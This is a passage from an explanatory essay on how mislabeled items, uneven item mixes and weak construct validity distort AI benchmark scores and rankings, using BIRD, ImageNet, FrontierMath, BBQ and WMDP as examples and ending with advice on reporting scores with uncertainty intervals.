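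$$\sigma_{\text{gap}}\le\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534}\approx3.10\%,\qquad 1.645\times3.10\%\approx5.09\%$$

The value 1.645 gives a one-sided confidence level of 95 percent. At that level, a gap of less than 5.09 points could be due to faulty answers alone, and the leading system cannot be distinguished from the next 20.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because two good systems will often give the same result on a faulty task, and correcting that task then leaves the gap between them unchanged. If they gave the same result on 80 percent of the faulty tasks, only about 113 corrections could change the gap. The threshold would then drop to about 2.3 points, which is still larger than many of the gaps between the top systems.

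The calculation is optimistic in assuming that corrections favour neither system. If only one system has learned the habits of BIRD's annotators, most corrections will favour the other. The changes will then add up instead of cancelling out, and even a gap of more than 5.09 points could disappear.

There is some reason to suspect this. BIRD's leaderboard has scores above 80 percent. If 37 percent of the answers are faulty, a system that scores 80 percent must match at least 46 percent of the faulty ones, even if it solves every sound task. By contrast, the four general-purpose language models in Zhou and colleagues' audit disagreed with the recorded queries on 37 to 45 percent of the tasks. But the leaderboard systems are presumably also better suited to the task, and a wrong query can happen to return the right result on the database used, so a system can match a faulty answer without making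 a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier audit that corrected part of BIRD and rescored the systems. Some moved by as many as nine places in the ranking.

### The mix of items

Uneven coverage can change a ranking even when every label is right. If a benchmark contains several groups of items, the score is an average of the accuracies on each group, weighted by its share of the items:

$$s=\sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

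Suppose Model C has an accuracy of 95 percent on questions from one region and 60 percent on questions from another, while Model D scores 90 and 85 percent:

| Share of the two regions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 percent | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| 50 and 50 percent | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Model C leads only when the second region supplies less than a sixth of the questions. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of questions, so readers have to decide which mix better matches the people who will use the model.

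ImageNet provides a real example, though it involves kinds of pictures rather than people or places. On pictures with exactly one class, EffNetV2 gets 88.8 percent right and Qwen3-VL gets 76.0 percent. But on the 284 of these pictures where identifying the object requires reading visible text, Qwen3-VL gets 91.5 percent right and EffNetV2 gets 82.0 percent. These pictures make up only 0.9 percent of the set, so they barely affect the average. Qwen3-VL would score higher overall in a collection where they made up more than about 58 percent, such as photographs of packaged food.

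Wrong labels can also make a model's scores differ between groups when its accuracy is the same. Suppose 1 percent of a benchmark's English labels and 10 percent of its Swahili labels are wrong. A model that is 90 percent accurate in both languages, and matches a tenth of the wrong labels, scores 89.2 percent in English and 82.0 percent in Swahili. Its developer might spend months improving its Swahili because of a gap caused by the labels.

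### When rankings survive errors

A common defence of flawed benchmarks is that people use them mainly to compare models, and that a ranking can be right even if every score is wrong. The formula shows when this works. For two models, the difference between their scores is:

$$s_1-s_2=(1-e)(a_1-a_2)+e\,(m_1-m_2)$$

If both models match wrong labels equally often, the last term is zero, so the measured gap shrinks slightly but the better model still leads. With 10 percent wrong labels, a 3-point gap on the correctly labeled items appears as 2.7 points.

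In practice, correcting wrong labels often changes rankings very little. In Guo's test of ImageNet-Hard, about a third of the labels were wrong, but correcting them hardly changed the ranking of 103 classifiers. In the ReImageNet comparison, the top two and bottom three models kept their places.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. The article describes how an eight-layer neural network beat all other programs on the ImageNet benchmark by a wide margin in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning. ImageNet's labels were no better then than they are now, but the margin was too large for label errors to matter, and researchers who followed that ranking were not misled.

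Correcting wrong labels can change the ranking of models with similar scores. In the ReImageNet comparison, the five models in the middle of the ranking were within 2.2 points of each other under the original labels, and all five changed places under the corrected ones.

It also fails when errors are systematic and some models have learned them. The two models in the first example differ by 50 points in m, enough to reverse their order. If nothing is known about m, only a gap larger than e, which is 37 points on BIRD, guarantees that the leading model is better on the sound items.

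A stable ranking can still be wrong. BIRD's systems are also scored on a hidden test set, so the development ranking can be partly replicated. For the top 30 systems, Kendall's τ between the development and test rankings is 0.66, which means that about one pair in six changes order. Zhou and colleagues had expected only 0.41 if the test set were clean and the development ranking as noisy as their model implies. They suggest that both sets may contain the same kinds of errors, so that a system that has learned them does well on both. They also mention that their model may exaggerate the noise, which seems at least as likely because the model is a worst case by design.

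Finally, a reliable ranking doesn't show how good a model is. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, rather than taking them from the web. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

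Many of the answers are whole numbers or formulas, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one, and m should be close to zero for every model. Suppose every error made a correct solution fail. A model that solved 80 percent of the sound problems would have scored 46 percent before the correction, and one that solved 60 percent would have scored 35 percent. If each model did as well on the repaired problems as on the sound ones, the correction would raise their scores to 80 and 60 percent without changing their order. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the real effect may have been smaller.

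The errors do undermine an earlier claim about absolute ability. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, before the update, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems. It allowed for errors in 10 percent to be safe, and concluded that another 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. With errors in 42 percent, all the unsolved problems could have been faulty.

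### What does the score measure?

Corrected labels and a sensible mix of items still don't show that a test measures the ability in its name. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, an idea from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for it:

- Content validity: the items cover all the important parts of the ability.
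- Predictive validity: the score predicts how well a model will do later, for instance in real work.
- Convergent validity: the score rises and falls with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: it does not do so equally with tests of other abilities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics to illustrate construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. But if those scores correlate just as strongly with scores on an unrelated test, they may reflect a more general ability.

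This seems to happen with some safety tests. *BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 blog post from the institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a form of item response theory that estimates several abilities for each model instead of one. The researchers found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning.

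Scores on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes often grouped with safety benchmarks, were much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect reasoning mistakes rather than age bias.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and hacking, and a model scores well by refusing or failing to answer. Models with stronger reasoning therefore tended to get lower scores, and a model could look safe just because it had very little knowledge. These problems would remain even if every label in both benchmarks were correct. But the analysis shows only which scores correlate across models, so it can't establish why a particular model failed a particular question.

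ImageNet scores also depend on more than recognising objects. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object and gave the models only the cut-outs. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91 to 58 percent, slightly below the 60 percent of Gemma 4, which had come last on whole pictures. When the cut-outs included as much of the surroundings as possible without showing another labelled object, EVA-02 was well ahead of Gemma 4 again, with 78 percent to 66. EVA-02 evidently relies heavily on the surroundings. This doesn't make its score on whole pictures wrong, and some of the objects are too small for anyone to recognise alone. But a developer who needs to identify isolated parts on a conveyor belt should not choose a model by that score.

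Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many do little to rule out such surprises. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 percent define the ability they are meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 35.2 percent include a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and fewer than 10 percent use complete real-world tasks. About a fifth require a particular output format, so a model can fail by misplacing a bracket. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa-like measure averaged 0.52).

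Whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, also tests reading and arithmetic, and its builders gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of calculation errors. In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about using it as evidence of "logical reasoning", which would need an argument that goes beyond the test itself.

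### Reporting a score when some labels are wrong

If a developer knows the error rate but not how often the model matches wrong labels, the formula still gives a range for its accuracy on the sound items:

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{s}{1-e}\right)$$

In the first example, this gives a range of 88.0 to 99.1 percent for Model A and 90.6 to 100 percent for Model B. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the scores which model is better.

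It is far more informative to check a random sample and score the models on it. Suppose the benchmark has 5,000 questions, and experts check 500 of them and find 50 wrong labels. A good report might then contain:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 5,000 questions, original labels | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on the 450 sound questions (95% interval) | 98.0% (96.2 to 98.9) | 95.1% (92.7 to 96.7) |
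| Agreement with the 50 wrong labels | 10% | 60% |

The two intervals overlap slightly, but the models answered the same questions, so it is better to look at the questions on which they differ. If only Model A is right on 18 of the 450 and only Model B on 5, the difference is 13 questions, or 2.9 points. With b = 18, c = 5 and n = 450, its margin of error is approximately:

$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{23-13^2/450}}{450}\approx2.1\text{ points}$$

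Model A's lead on the sound questions is therefore between about 0.8 and 5.0 points. Model B ranks higher on the full benchmark because its answers match wrong labels. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed.

The report should give the benchmark's version, the details of the label check, and whether every valid answer counts as correct when a question has several. For a claim about a mixed population, it should also list each group's accuracy, number of items and weight, so that readers can apply their own weights.

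Developers who can't check a sample themselves may be able to look up an existing audit. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. If an audit finds an error rate of 10 percent, developers can accurately report Model B's score as "91.5 percent by the original labels, about a tenth of which are wrong," so readers know not to make much of a 2-point lead.
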